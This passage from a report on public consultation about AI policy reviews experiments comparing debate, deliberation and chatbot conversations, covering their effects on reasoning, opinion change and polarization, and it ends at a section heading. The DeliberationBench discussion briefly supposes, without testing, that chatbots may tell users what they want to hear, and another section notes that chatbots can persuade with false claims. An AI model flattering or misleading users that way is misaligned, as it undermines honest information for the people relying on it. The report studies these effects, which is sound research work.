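The second experiment, with 2,134 people in Austria in November and December 2021, used the same design but asked about compulsory vaccination, which the Austrian government had just announced. Opinion was bitterly divided, and almost 70% of respondents started at one of the four most extreme points on the scale, compared with 37% in Germany.

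In both countries, the contestatory and open groups justified their views more deeply than the collaborative group but made fewer constructive proposals. In Germany, about half of the collaborative group made one, compared with 11% of the open group, who were asked an open question, and 5% of the contestatory group, whose views were challenged. The collaborative group's higher rate is to be expected because its members were asked to combine two positions, though about half of them still didn't.

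These results give Manin only partial support. Stocker and colleagues had expected the contestatory prompt to produce the deepest reasoning, followed by the open prompt. But the open prompt also led to deeper justification than the collaborative prompt to find common ground, so people didn't need to be personally challenged to justify their views. They had all just read arguments for and against, though, so even the open group had met the kind of opposition Manin recommends. The experiment can't show how well they would have reasoned without it. It also can't show whether the contestatory and open prompts improved justification or the collaborative prompt reduced it, because the other two groups wrote nothing that could serve as a baseline.

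The effects on opinions differed between the countries. For each group, the table shows whether more people moved towards the other side, or became more extreme, than in the placebo group.

| | Germany: towards the other side | Germany: more extreme | Austria: towards the other side | Austria: more extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Contestatory | Yes | No | No | Yes |
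| Collaborative | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Open | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In Germany the average position was 6.7 both before and after, although 42% of respondents moved by at least one point, a quarter towards the other side and 17% towards a more extreme position. The contestatory prompt drew more negative words than the other two, but it still brought people closer to the other side, and it did not make more people shift to a more extreme position than the placebo did. That counts against the view that challenging people only hardens their positions. But none of the prompts moved the minority who put civil liberties first towards the other side.

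In Austria only 16% of participants changed their opinions at all, and the open prompt was the only one that moderated opinions. Asking people to find common ground backfired as badly as confronting them. Stocker and colleagues suggest that in such a bitter dispute people took even a request for common ground as a challenge to their position. The replies partly support this, because the common-ground and confrontational prompts both drew more negative words than the open one.

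The Austrian finding rests on only 159 people who became more extreme, an average of 32 in each of the five groups, so the differences between the groups amount to a few dozen people at most. The two surveys also asked about different things, one about an abstract choice between values and the other about an injection that the state was going to require. The change could therefore be due to either the difference in topic or the difference in polarization.

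Writing a single reply is also very different from taking part in a debate or an assembly. Nobody answered the respondents, and they had no audience, no allies and no reputation to protect. A second or third round of challenge might have improved their arguments or made them angrier.

For AI policy, the German results are probably the better guide for now, because AI does not yet divide the American parties sharply and people seldom hold views on testing or licensing as strongly as Austrians held theirs on vaccination. A dispute over a particular data centre might be more like the Austrian case, and a facilitator would do well to begin it with an open question.

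### Declaring a position before discussion

An earlier experiment in Geneva did involve group discussion. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) brought together 122 students on two evenings in March 2012 to discuss whether foreigners who had lived in the canton for eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. About 44% of the students were foreign citizens. The students talked in 12 groups for about 75 minutes, without a briefing or experts.

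The groups differed only in what the moderator asked members to do at the start. In four groups, members had to take a position and justify it. In another four, they could only introduce themselves. In the remaining four, they began with the values and facts that might matter to the decision, and took positions after about 40 minutes. The researchers coded all 1,361 contributions.

| | No position at the start | Position at the start | Reflection first |
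|---|---|---|---|
| Average movement in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Average net change | −1.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Significant gain in factual knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contributions that raised a relevant point | 81% | 91% | 81% |
| Contributions without real content | 16% | 7% | 15% |
| Stated positions that came with a reason | 76% | 85% | 92% |

The differences in the last row could be due to chance, so the clearest advantage of stating a position first was that members made more relevant comments and fewer empty ones.

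The groups that began without positions changed their minds most, but apparently not for good reasons. The researchers estimated how much each person's change depended on the rest of the group's initial views. In the groups that began without positions, each extra point of initial support from the median other member made a person's change 1.14 points more favourable. On this estimate, people became more favourable if that member had started above about 7.7 on the 0 to 10 scale, and less favourable if below. Where members declared a position first, each extra point added only 0.17 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

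This supports Manin's point about conformity. All the students had filled in a questionnaire before they talked, so a private answer may not be enough to protect people from group pressure. Saying what they thought out loud seems to have made the difference. But people may then stick to a position to avoid embarrassment, and this experiment can't distinguish that from independent thinking.

Each procedure had four groups, so one unusual discussion could have influenced the results a good deal. The participants were university students, who are used to defending a view. Nobody had to argue for an assigned side or try to win, so the experiment tested visible disagreement rather than debate.

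Baccaro and colleagues also object that the groups without positions became less favourable to voting rights for foreigners, contrary to the conclusions of most political philosophers. Somebody consulting the public on AI shouldn't use that test, because the organisers may need to know that members reject what experts in ethics recommend. The lack of learning and the influence of the group are better reasons to distrust the result.

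### Assigned critics

Research on management decisions has studied a more direct form of opposition. In devil's advocacy, someone has the job of attacking a plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, one side presents a plan and the other a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* counts 52 studies since the first in 1969.

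Stocker and colleagues describe a 1986 laboratory study in which Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both methods with consensus-seeking. The groups with built-in conflict examined their assumptions more critically and made better recommendations, but members of the consensus groups were more willing to accept their group's decision and keep working together.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, then used new data to investigate where the improvement came from. Groups with a devil's advocate or a rival plan produced significantly better recommendations than their members did individually, on average, but consensus groups did not.

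In 1984, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* described the earlier findings on the two methods as conflicting. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise past research more favourably, but their summary compares the methods with decisions based on unchallenged expert advice. That comparison is relevant to an assembly that hears one expert on how AI works, but it doesn't show that a critic would improve on a lively discussion among the members.

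Business strategy also differs from public policy because people broadly agree on a company's goals, so researchers can ask specialists to grade a plan for it. Whether a county should keep staff whose work an AI system could do depends partly on what residents value. A critic in that dispute can expose a false assumption about cost, but there is no agreed standard for grading the answer.

Evidence from a real mini-public is consistent with the laboratory studies. The first Australian Citizens' Parliament used appreciative inquiry, which directs members towards what already works well and how to build on it, and treats blame and fault-finding as unhelpful. Curato, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2013), in *Appreciative and contestatory inquiry in deliberative forums*, conclude that relying on this approach alone prevents a group from deliberating properly, and that organisers should balance it with contestation.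 Their study covers only one event, so it can't prove that a different approach would have produced better reasoning. But their warning applies to assemblies on AI whose question already assumes a benefit, as one version of Snohomish County's did.

### Debate and deliberation in the classroom

The closest comparison of actual debate and deliberation comes from schools. In a 2021 study, McAvoy and McAvoy surveyed 165 high school students before and after they discussed controversial political issues on a civic education programme in Washington. Some students took part in a team debate, while others deliberated in small groups.

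The students who deliberated reported participating more and feeling more comfortable than those who debated. They also ended up closer to agreement, while the debaters' views were more polarized afterwards than before. The students enjoyed the two activities about equally, although girls were more likely to report a bad experience.

Critics of debate would predict this result, but the activities also differed in group size. In a team debate most students wait while someone else speaks, whereas everyone in a small group gets a turn. That probably explains some of the difference in participation, and perhaps in comfort. More consensus isn't evidence of better reasoning either. In the Geneva experiment, members could write joint or separate recommendations, and the groups that began without positions handed in the fewest separate ones even though they had learned least.

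### Debating with an AI partner

AI systems let researchers vary the style of an argument while keeping the other speaker the same. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) did this with 527 Americans in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. Of these, 469 argued with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 for a median of 16 minutes about a subject such as postal voting or oil drilling, and the other 58 wrote an essay alone.

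The researchers randomly assigned people to argue for or against their own opinion, and the chatbot took the opposite side. In some conversations it debated, and kept trying to win with openings such as "No offense, but...". In others it held a discussion, looking for common ground and asking what it was missing.

People who defended their own opinion moved towards the chatbot's position instead of becoming more entrenched, and they moved further than people who had defended their opinion in an essay. The gap between how favourably they rated people on their own side and people on the other side also shrank, by 0.34 of a standard deviation after a debate and 0.27 after a discussion. These figures are too close to tell apart, so the chatbot's aggressive manner did no measurable harm when people argued their own case.

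That contradicts the classroom study, possibly because the adults were alone with a machine and could concede a point without losing face in front of friends. Another possible reason is that they met much better opposing arguments than most teenagers could produce. Organisers can't assume that a public meeting would work the same way.

Arguing against their own opinion had less immediate effect on participants than defending it, shrinking the gap in ratings by about 0.2 of a standard deviation less. People in this role also reported less understanding of the other side's perspective than those who made the same case in an essay. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an eloquent chatbot defending a person's real opinion gave them little reason to reconsider it. In this role, a collaborative chatbot did better than a combative one by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Because 17% of those assigned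 to argue against their own view failed to do so, the role's effect may be larger than measured.

The study included few essay writers for comparison, and a third of the participants did not return for a second session two weeks later. Among those who returned after defending their own opinion, the improvement in ratings of the other side had disappeared, although the second session was on a new subject. The researchers measured attitudes and empathy more than the quality of arguments, so the study is better evidence on whether debating hurts relations than on whether it improves reasoning.

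Two other studies from 2026 come closer to measuring reasoning. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) varied whether an AI partner was on the participant's political side and whether it agreed with them. Discussion quality was highest when a partner from the other side disagreed, mainly because participants responded more closely to what it had written and developed their own points further. The result is exploratory, but it is what Manin would expect.

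In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before they joined a discussion with other people. They trusted an opposing chatbot less than the other kinds and thought the communication was worse, yet it shifted their opinions more. Organisers who judge a session by how much participants liked it could therefore drop the part that may have made them think hardest. The shift alone doesn't prove that it did, since chatbots can also persuade people with false claims.

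### Arguing the other side's case

Switching sides seems to work better when people have time to prepare. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) randomly assigned 203 people, mostly students, to argue for either their own side or the opposite side of a divisive issue such as abortion law. Participants had 25 minutes to prepare. Then 151 of them debated another participant in an anonymous text chat, while the other 52 only wrote down their case.

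Other participants judged the results. To win, a person had to have the better argument and convince the judges that they believed it. Someone arguing against their own opinion therefore had to make the case as its supporters would, because a weak version would reveal that they didn't believe it.

People who wrote for the side opposite their own moved towards it by 0.91 of a standard deviation. Those who debated for the opposite side moved by 0.61, although the paper's abstract gives 0.51, and those who debated for their own side moved by only 0.19. Most of the change remained two to six weeks later, at 0.73 for the writers and 0.50 for those who had debated for the opposite side. Winning made no reliable difference, so the effect probably came from preparing the case.

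Writing for the other side improved people's feelings towards those on that side by 0.45 of a standard deviation at first, but the improvement had vanished by the follow-up. Debating for the other side improved them by 0.26 at first and 0.37 at the follow-up. Gamba and colleagues conclude that debate has the more lasting benefit. That is possible, but the evidence is weak because they held all the debates first and the writing sessions afterwards, instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other. The writing groups were also small, and the margins of error at the follow-up overlap.

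The size of the change in opinion is a reason for caution in a consultation. If people move towards a view because they had to argue for it, the organisers can influence the result by how they assign the roles. Suppose 100 people are evenly split on a ban on some use of AI, and the organisers have all of them argue for the ban. Support for it would probably rise, even if the arguments on both sides were equally good. Organisers should have everyone argue both sides, or assign equal numbers to each side at random and check whether people's final answers depend on which side they argued.

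### What organisers can use

Asking members to state a position before they discuss is the easiest of these techniques to use, and the Geneva experiment tested it in real groups. It improved relevance and protected members from the group's influence, but they changed their views less. That is a small drawback for an organiser who wants to know what people think after learning and doesn't need them to converge. To reduce the pressure to stay consistent, a facilitator could collect short written statements and read them out without names. That version would need its own test, because the benefit may depend on people speaking for themselves.

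Opposing witnesses are already common. Deliberative polls use panels of competing experts, and the Irish jurors cross-examined theirs. Manin would go further by having speakers argue directly for and against one proposal. They would have to keep to its merits and declare any interest in the outcome, and the audience could question them. None of the experiments here isolates the effect of this format. Deliberative polls can't either, because they combine expert questioning with a briefing and group discussion, as Baccaro and colleagues point out. In the closest test, the information-only group in the German experiment read balanced arguments, which moved some people towards the other side and made others more extreme.

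Choosing witnesses also means deciding which disagreement matters. American regulators once required broadcasters to present opposing views on controversial subjects. According to Manin, the rule collapsed partly because of repeated litigation over what counted as an opposing view, and partly because stations avoided controversy altogether. An assembly on AI would also have to decide what counts as an opposing view. LeCun and Mitchell opposed the Munk motion for different reasons, so the discussion would depend on which of them members heard. After a first round of discussion, members could choose which claims they want someone to attack.

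Assigned critics have the longest record of testing, though mainly on business decisions. An assembly could ask one member at each table to find faults in a draft recommendation, and rotate the job so that nobody is resented for always doing it. In Snohomish County, such a critic might have asked who would pay for regular audits. Members would likely feel less attached to the result, which matters for a body that needs 80% of the vote to pass anything. A critic should therefore probably come in while the text can still change, not just before the vote.

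The German and Austrian results suggest combining ways of talking, because the prompts that deepened justification produced few proposals, and justification weakened under the one prompt that did produce them. Stocker and colleagues recommend using contestatory, collaborative and open talk in sequence. An assembly could hear the case against each option and then look for common ground. The idea is sensible, but they didn't test it, since each respondent received only one prompt.

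The closest thing to a test of whether order matters is the Geneva procedure that began with reflection and moved on to positions after 40 minutes. Baccaro and colleagues had hoped it would combine good argument with open minds. Participants did learn as much as those who declared a position first, but compared with the groups without positions, their contributions were no more relevant and their opinions moved less. Combining two methods therefore doesn't guarantee the benefits of both. Starting with debate could also commit people to positions they later find hard to give up.

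An online deliberative poll on AI could settle much of this at little extra cost. People in the same room influence one another, so researchers need many rooms, not just many people, and an assembly with five tables is too small. The 2025 forum on AI agents had around 500 participants in groups of about ten, or some 50 rooms. An automated moderator could ask half of the groups to challenge a proposal and then look for common ground, and the other half to look for common ground first. Coders who did not know the order could then score the transcripts for justification and constructive proposals, as Stocker and colleagues did with their written replies.

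## Opinion change and polarization

Psychologists have often found that people who discuss a subject together become more extreme in their views, an unwelcome effect for organisers who hope that discussion will help people understand AI policy better. Most field research on whether mini-publics avoid this effect concerns American party politics, so applying its results to AI policy requires some care.

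### The law of group polarization

Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) that after discussing an issue, members of a group usually move further in the direction they were already leaning. For example, residents who tentatively favour gun control would strongly favour it after meeting to discuss it. By the same reasoning, residents with mild doubts about a data centre would come to strongly oppose it.

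One cause of polarization is a limited pool of arguments. Suppose ten residents meet to discuss the data centre, eight mildly against it and two in favour, and each gives the best argument for their own view. A member who weighs all ten arguments fairly will become more opposed, even though the balance of arguments reflects who attended and not the merits of the case.

The other cause is social comparison. People notice what the rest of the group thinks and adjust their own position, either because they take it as information or because they care about their reputation. Sunstein cites experiments in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth. Participants normally made a mistake less than 1% of the time, but this rose to 37% when the other people in the room, who were all working for Asch, had given the same wrong answer.

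Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that deliberative polls have features meant to block both causes. Organisers assign people to small groups at random, so most groups contain a mixture of views. This mixture, the balanced briefing, the competing experts and the moderators who raise neglected arguments all widen the pool of arguments. The ban on a show of hands and the confidential final questionnaire limit social pressure. Citizens' assemblies share most of these features, but their members have to agree on a text, which exposes them to more group pressure.

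Sunstein accepted that Fishkin's groups did not systematically polarize, and he credited the briefing materials. His law of group polarization therefore applies mainly to like-minded people deliberating on their own. He also pointed out that nobody can decide what mix of views a group needs without first judging which views deserve a hearing. Choosing a mix is harder for AI policy because worry about AI crosses party lines. In a group of five Democrats and five Republicans, all ten could think AI is moving too fast.

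Research hasn't settled whether discussion polarizes people. *Beyond Polarization* cites a 2023 review of 80 papers, in which reports of increased polarization were about as common as reports of decreased polarization. The effect evidently depends a great deal on the details of each event.

### America in One Room

The best-known test of a mini-public's effect on polarization took place in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin and colleagues brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to a hotel for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 answered the same questions at home.

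The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other, and most members of each party who had an opinion were on their party's side. The table gives average ratings for seven of the 26.

| Proposal | Democrats: before | After | Republicans: before | After | Gap: before | After |
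|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 | 9.25 | 4.64 | 6.11 | 4.10 | 3.14 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 | 1.84 | 7.52 | 5.72 | 5.65 | 3.88 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 | 5.05 | 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 | 4.14 | 2.16 |
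| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 | 2.92 | 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 | 7.94 | 3.49 | 2.96 | 4.59 | 4.98 |

The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, while the control group hardly changed. Compared with the control group, the parties moved significantly closer, or ended up on the same side, on 20 of the proposals.

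Where the parties moved closer together, they usually did so without both moving towards the centre. By the researchers' count, both parties moved towards it on only five of the 26 proposals. On refugees, both parties became more welcoming, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. On the bond for newborns, both parties became more opposed, and Democratic support fell from 62% to 21%. Opinion moved left on immigration and right on the economy, so the weekend did not favour one party throughout.

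Participants who started at 0 or 10 also moved towards the other party on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement comes from the scale itself, because a person who answers 10 can only stay there or move down. But the same limit applied to controls who started at 0 or 10, and participants converged significantly more than those controls.

A similar narrowing on AI is unlikely today. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that were not extremely polarized. AI regulation currently resembles those 21 proposals, because majorities of both parties already favour several of the rules that pollsters have asked about. The study would be more relevant if AI policy became a party issue.

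Participants also felt warmer toward the other party. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20.2 to 34.6. After subtracting the slight changes in the control group, the effects were 13.8 and 14.9 points. These effects are large, but both parties still rated each other far below themselves. The ten Republicans with the most extreme answers on policy warmed the most, from 5 to 29, but the group is very small and had the most room to rise.

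Fishkin and colleagues attribute the warmth to participants meeting as equals and writing questions for the experts together. They may be right, but the participants also spent three days together in a hotel, which may have contributed. Comparing them with a group that shared the hotel and meals but didn't discuss policy would show how much of the effect came from deliberation.

### What was left a year later

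In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the participants and controls again in July 2020. They combined the answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Participants' average score | Before | Straight after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
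| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

By the follow-up, most of the opinion change had disappeared, except on health care, and what remained could no longer be distinguished from the change in the control group. Dislike of the other party had also returned. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a short account by the researchers, notes that the follow-up coincided with a heated presidential campaign and the isolation of the pandemic.

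The persuasive effect of the human and AI persuaders in Hackenburg's experiments also faded over about ten months. If fading is a reason to distrust the swing in a debate, it is also a reason to distrust deliberative polls. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a consultation measures what people think while the arguments are fresh, so it doesn't matter if they later forget them. That is a good answer when the consultation informs a single decision, but it is less convincing for a rule that needs public support for years. A government that licensed AI systems on a panel's advice might find that even the panel's members had changed their minds.

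The groups did still differ in how they planned to vote. In October 2020, 59.5% of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with 4 points among the controls. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that the weekend had made participants more interested in politics. Ten months after it, they were following the campaign more closely than the controls, were more likely to think their own opinions "worth listening to", and knew more about who controlled Congress.

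Part of the gap existed before the Dallas event. Participants started out a third of a point more liberal on policy than the controls, and slightly fewer of them were Republicans. A statistical model that accounted for starting views still underestimated how many participants with middling policy scores would choose Biden, so the starting difference probably does not explain the whole gap. The researchers add that in another election the advantage could go to the other party. A Republican legislator might still wonder whether the weekend was neutral, and organisers of a deliberation on AI should expect the same question from whichever side loses support.

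### Persuasion at the table

While America in One Room compared people who deliberated with people who did not, *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) compared people who sat at different tables during a day of town hall meetings on the American budget deficit. The meetings were held in 19 cities on 26 June 2010, with nearly 3,000 participants. Local groups had recruited the participants, who were not a random sample of the public, but organisers shuffled cards to assign them to tables, usually with about ten people at each. By chance, some tables were mostly liberal, some mostly conservative and some mixed.

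Before and after the discussions, participants gave their views on six ways to reduce the deficit, such as taxing the rich or cutting defence. Esterling and colleagues treat each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = left–right position + view of the particular proposal + noise

Some changes in survey answers are noise, because people often tick a different box the second time without having changed their minds. Persuasion is a change in either a person's left-right position or their view of a specific proposal. Someone who becomes more supportive of both taxing the rich and cutting defence spending has probably moved to the left. Someone whose answer changes only on a federal sales tax, which doesn't divide left from right, has changed their view of that proposal.

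People of every persuasion moved towards the side that was better represented at their table. The researchers did not find that conservatives reacted more and more strongly as their tables became more conservative, or liberals as theirs became more liberal. That pattern would be expected if discussion made like-minded people increasingly extreme.

This result is narrower than the title suggests. Suppose each additional conservative at a table of ten moves everyone there 0.1 points to the right. A table with nine conservatives would then end up 0.4 points to the right of a table with five. The effect per person doesn't grow as the number of conservatives rises, but tables that lean in opposite directions still move apart, which is a good reason to include a mix of views at each table.

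People at the same table also shifted in the same direction on particular proposals, in ways that their political ideology did not explain. Liberals, moderates and conservatives did so to the same extent. Participants who found the discussion informative were the most likely to move against their usual side. Among them, liberals became more willing to cut spending programmes, and conservatives became more willing to tax the rich.

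Esterling and colleagues doubt that people were merely conforming, because everyone filled in the final survey privately. But privacy gives only limited protection against conformity. The Geneva students also answered privately, and those who had not declared a position at the start still shifted with their group. Opinions at a table would also move together if people followed one confident speaker.

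The researchers found the same patterns in a 2007 event on health care in California, so the patterns are unlikely to be a fluke. Neither event can show how attending changed people overall, because everyone in the comparison attended.

### Warmer feelings, wider disagreement

A pilot experiment in Hong Kong produced the outcome that organisers fear, despite several of the usual safeguards. For *Reducing Political Polarization in Hong Kong*, Shen and Yu (2021) brought 12 people together in August 2020, a year after mass protests had split the city, to discuss whether to pass further national security laws under Article 23 of the city's constitution. Two groups, each with three supporters and three opponents, talked for 90 minutes. One group deliberated with a balanced booklet, a set of rules and an active facilitator, while the other had a casual discussion.

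| Rating of the new laws, 0 to 10 | Before | Straight after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Opponent | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Opponent | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Supporter | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Supporter | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Supporter | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.67 |

Five of the six people who deliberated moved away from the other side, but the group's average did not change, so reporting only the average would have hidden these shifts. The spread of opinion also grew in the casual discussion, but by less.

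Over the same 90 minutes, people came to like their opponents more. Shen and Yu measured how much higher participants rated people who agreed with them than people who disagreed. This gap fell from 2.3 to 0.7 points in the deliberating group and from 3.5 to 0.7 in the casual group. A month later the gaps had grown to 1.8 and 1.7, but they were still smaller than at the start.

Opinions may have moved apart because the facilitator asked members to state and defend their attitude to the laws, which Stanford's moderators avoid doing. This is more likely than a one-sided pool of arguments, since each group had three people on each side and a balanced booklet. But with six people in each group and no comparison group that stayed at home, the pattern could also be due to chance.

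Another 50 people watched half an hour of video from one of the two sessions. Their opinions on the laws spread out only slightly. Those who watched the deliberation felt a little warmer towards the other side afterwards and warmer still a month later, as the gap shrank from 3.6 to 2.9 and then 2.4. Those who watched the casual discussion were back where they had started. These results are only enough to justify a larger study. If that study confirmed them, broadcasting an assembly on AI could extend some of its benefits to people who were not invited.

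### Who changes places with whom

Averages and spreads leave out something else, namely whether the same people hold the same relative positions afterwards. *Beyond Polarization* calls the reshuffling of those positions opinion mixing, and measures it with Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. The calculation takes every possible pair of people and checks whether the one who was more favourable before the discussion is still the more favourable one afterwards:

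τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose five people rate a proposal 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at first, and 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 at the end. The group's average and spread are unchanged, but the first two people have swapped places, and so have the third and fourth. Of the 10 possible pairs of people, eight keep their order and two reverse, so Kendall's τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

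| What happens | Ratings afterwards | Spread | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up by one | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Same | 1 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the middle | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | Halved | 1 |
| Two pairs change places | 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 | Same | 0.6 |
| The order reverses completely | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Same | −1 |

Some pairs will reverse in any repeated survey because people answer inconsistently, so the figure means little without a control group. Both of Meta's forums had one. The 2022 forum, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, covered bullying and safety in the metaverse, Meta's name for shared virtual spaces. The 2023 forum, with 1,529 participants in four countries, covered AI chatbots.

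| | Metaverse, 2022 | AI chatbots, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median τ, participants | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Median τ, controls | 0.296 | 0.385 |
| Questions on which participants mixed more than controls | 69 of 71 | 41 of 44 |
| Questions on which participants' opinions spread out | 28 of 71 | 4 of 44 |
| Questions on which controls' opinions spread out | 2 of 71 | 1 of 44 |

The order of participants' opinions changed more than that of controls on almost every question, so the effect is clearly real, but it is small. On a typical chatbot question, the share of reversed pairs, (1 − τ)/2, was about 34% among participants and 31% among controls. Most of the change in order would therefore have happened even if no one had taken part.

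Changes in the spread of opinions are just as relevant to Sunstein's fear. Participants' opinions on AI chatbots moved closer together on 40 of the 44 questions, often by more than the control group's did. On the metaverse, participants' opinions moved further apart on 39% of questions, while the control group's almost never did. Both results came from the same company, laboratory and online platform, so organisers can't promise that deliberation will bring opinions together, even on a subject similar to one where it already has.

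*Beyond Polarization* interprets mixing as a sign that people had genuinely reconsidered their views, but conformity within small groups could also produce it. For example, two rooms might each have one person at 3 and one at 7. If vocal supporters pull everyone in the first room up three points and vocal critics pull everyone in the second down three, the order within each room stays the same. But the person who started at 3 in the first room is now at 6, and the person who started at 7 in the second is at 4, so their order has reversed.

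At another event, held in 2021, 617 people connected with American colleges discussed political and economic reforms in 116 online groups. Researchers used an AI model to code 6,232 statements from the transcripts. Groups in which people mostly spoke in favour of a proposal became more favourable to it, including members who had said nothing on the subject. This is what one would expect if hearing mostly one side's arguments shifts people's opinions.

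The link was stronger where speakers justified their positions better, which suggests that people responded to reasons and not just to numbers. But in the coding, justification meant giving examples or anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can persuade people even if it isn't typical. Arguments that were new to the discussion had no detectable extra influence. The event also had no control group, and people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing had already convinced them.

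### Deliberative polls as a standard for chatbots

Some researchers trust the opinion shifts in deliberative polls enough to judge AI systems by them. Chatbots influence what people think about policy, and it is hard to say when this is acceptable without taking a side. *DeliberationBench* avoids the problem by judging the process. If a conversation with a chatbot moves people in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, the chatbot's influence is probably benign.

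The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and took 65 proposals from four earlier polls, including America in One Room and Meta's forum on chatbots. Each person rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted for about ten minutes with one of six AI models from 2025, and rated them again. Three-quarters discussed the topic, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.9 points on American politics and 1.3 on AI.

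Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the chats, both on politics and on AI. This link did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, although users liked some of them much more than others.

This result also bears on Sunstein's law. A person alone with a chatbot has no group to conform to, so if opinion still moves in the same direction, the movement in a deliberative poll is probably due partly to arguments and information, not only to social pressure.

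The chats did not bring people's opinions closer together, however. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls but did not change significantly in the chats. The overall spread of opinion shrank by 0.13 points in the polls and grew by about 0.1 points after the chats, though this growth was not clearly different from that in the travel group. *DeliberationBench* suggests that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, but did not test this. Meeting an opponent may also bring opinions closer in a way that reading about their arguments does not.

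Whether poll shifts deserve to be the standard is a separate question. In their favour, people who disagree about a wealth tax can still agree that a balanced briefing and a mixed group are a fair way to think about one. But there are several reasons for doubt:

- A poll inherits any slant in its briefing, and a chatbot with the same slant would score well.
- The comparison uses averages. In the Hong Kong group the average stayed still while five of six people moved apart, so a chatbot could match a poll's average and still divide its users.
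- A correlation ignores size. A chatbot that moved people in the same directions as a poll but three times as far would look just as good.
- Most of the shifts in America in One Room had disappeared ten months later, and it isn't obvious why the standard should be what people thought on the Sunday afternoon.
- A chatbot could do better than the poll, for example by correcting an error in the briefing, and would lose marks for it.

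The AI questions raise a further concern because they come from a 2023 forum that Meta commissioned, and one of the six models tested was Meta's own. Nothing suggests that this affected the result, but a company should not supply the standard by which others judge its product. Participants in 2023 were also discussing much weaker chatbots, so informed people might answer differently now. The researchers advise developers not to train models towards the benchmark. It is more useful for spotting possible problems. When a chatbot moves people in the opposite direction from a well-run poll, somebody should find out why, especially if the change would benefit the company that made the chatbot.

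### The missing data on debates

There appear to be no comparable controlled data on debate audiences. Neither the AI debates in Toronto, San Francisco and Dallas nor the Harvard event had a control group, and the debates' organisers published no ratings of how each side felt about the other. *Beyond Polarization* lists adversarial settings as a subject for future research. The German and Austrian experiments challenged people's views, but respondents took part alone at a screen and had no team to support.

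The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that debates polarize their audiences and deliberation does not. A swing in the audience's vote can't settle the question, because it measures how many more people ended up on one side, not how strongly they hold their views.

When more people want tickets than the hall can hold, a debate series could fill this gap at little cost by allocating seats by lot and sending every applicant the same questionnaire before and after the debate. Respondents would need to rate their agreement with the motion from 0 to 10, instead of answering yes or no, and rate how much they like people who disagree with them. Comparing applicants who got a seat with those who didn't would show whether a three-point swing had concealed growing polarization, and whether the debate had made the two sides like each other less.

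## How well informed the resulting judgements are

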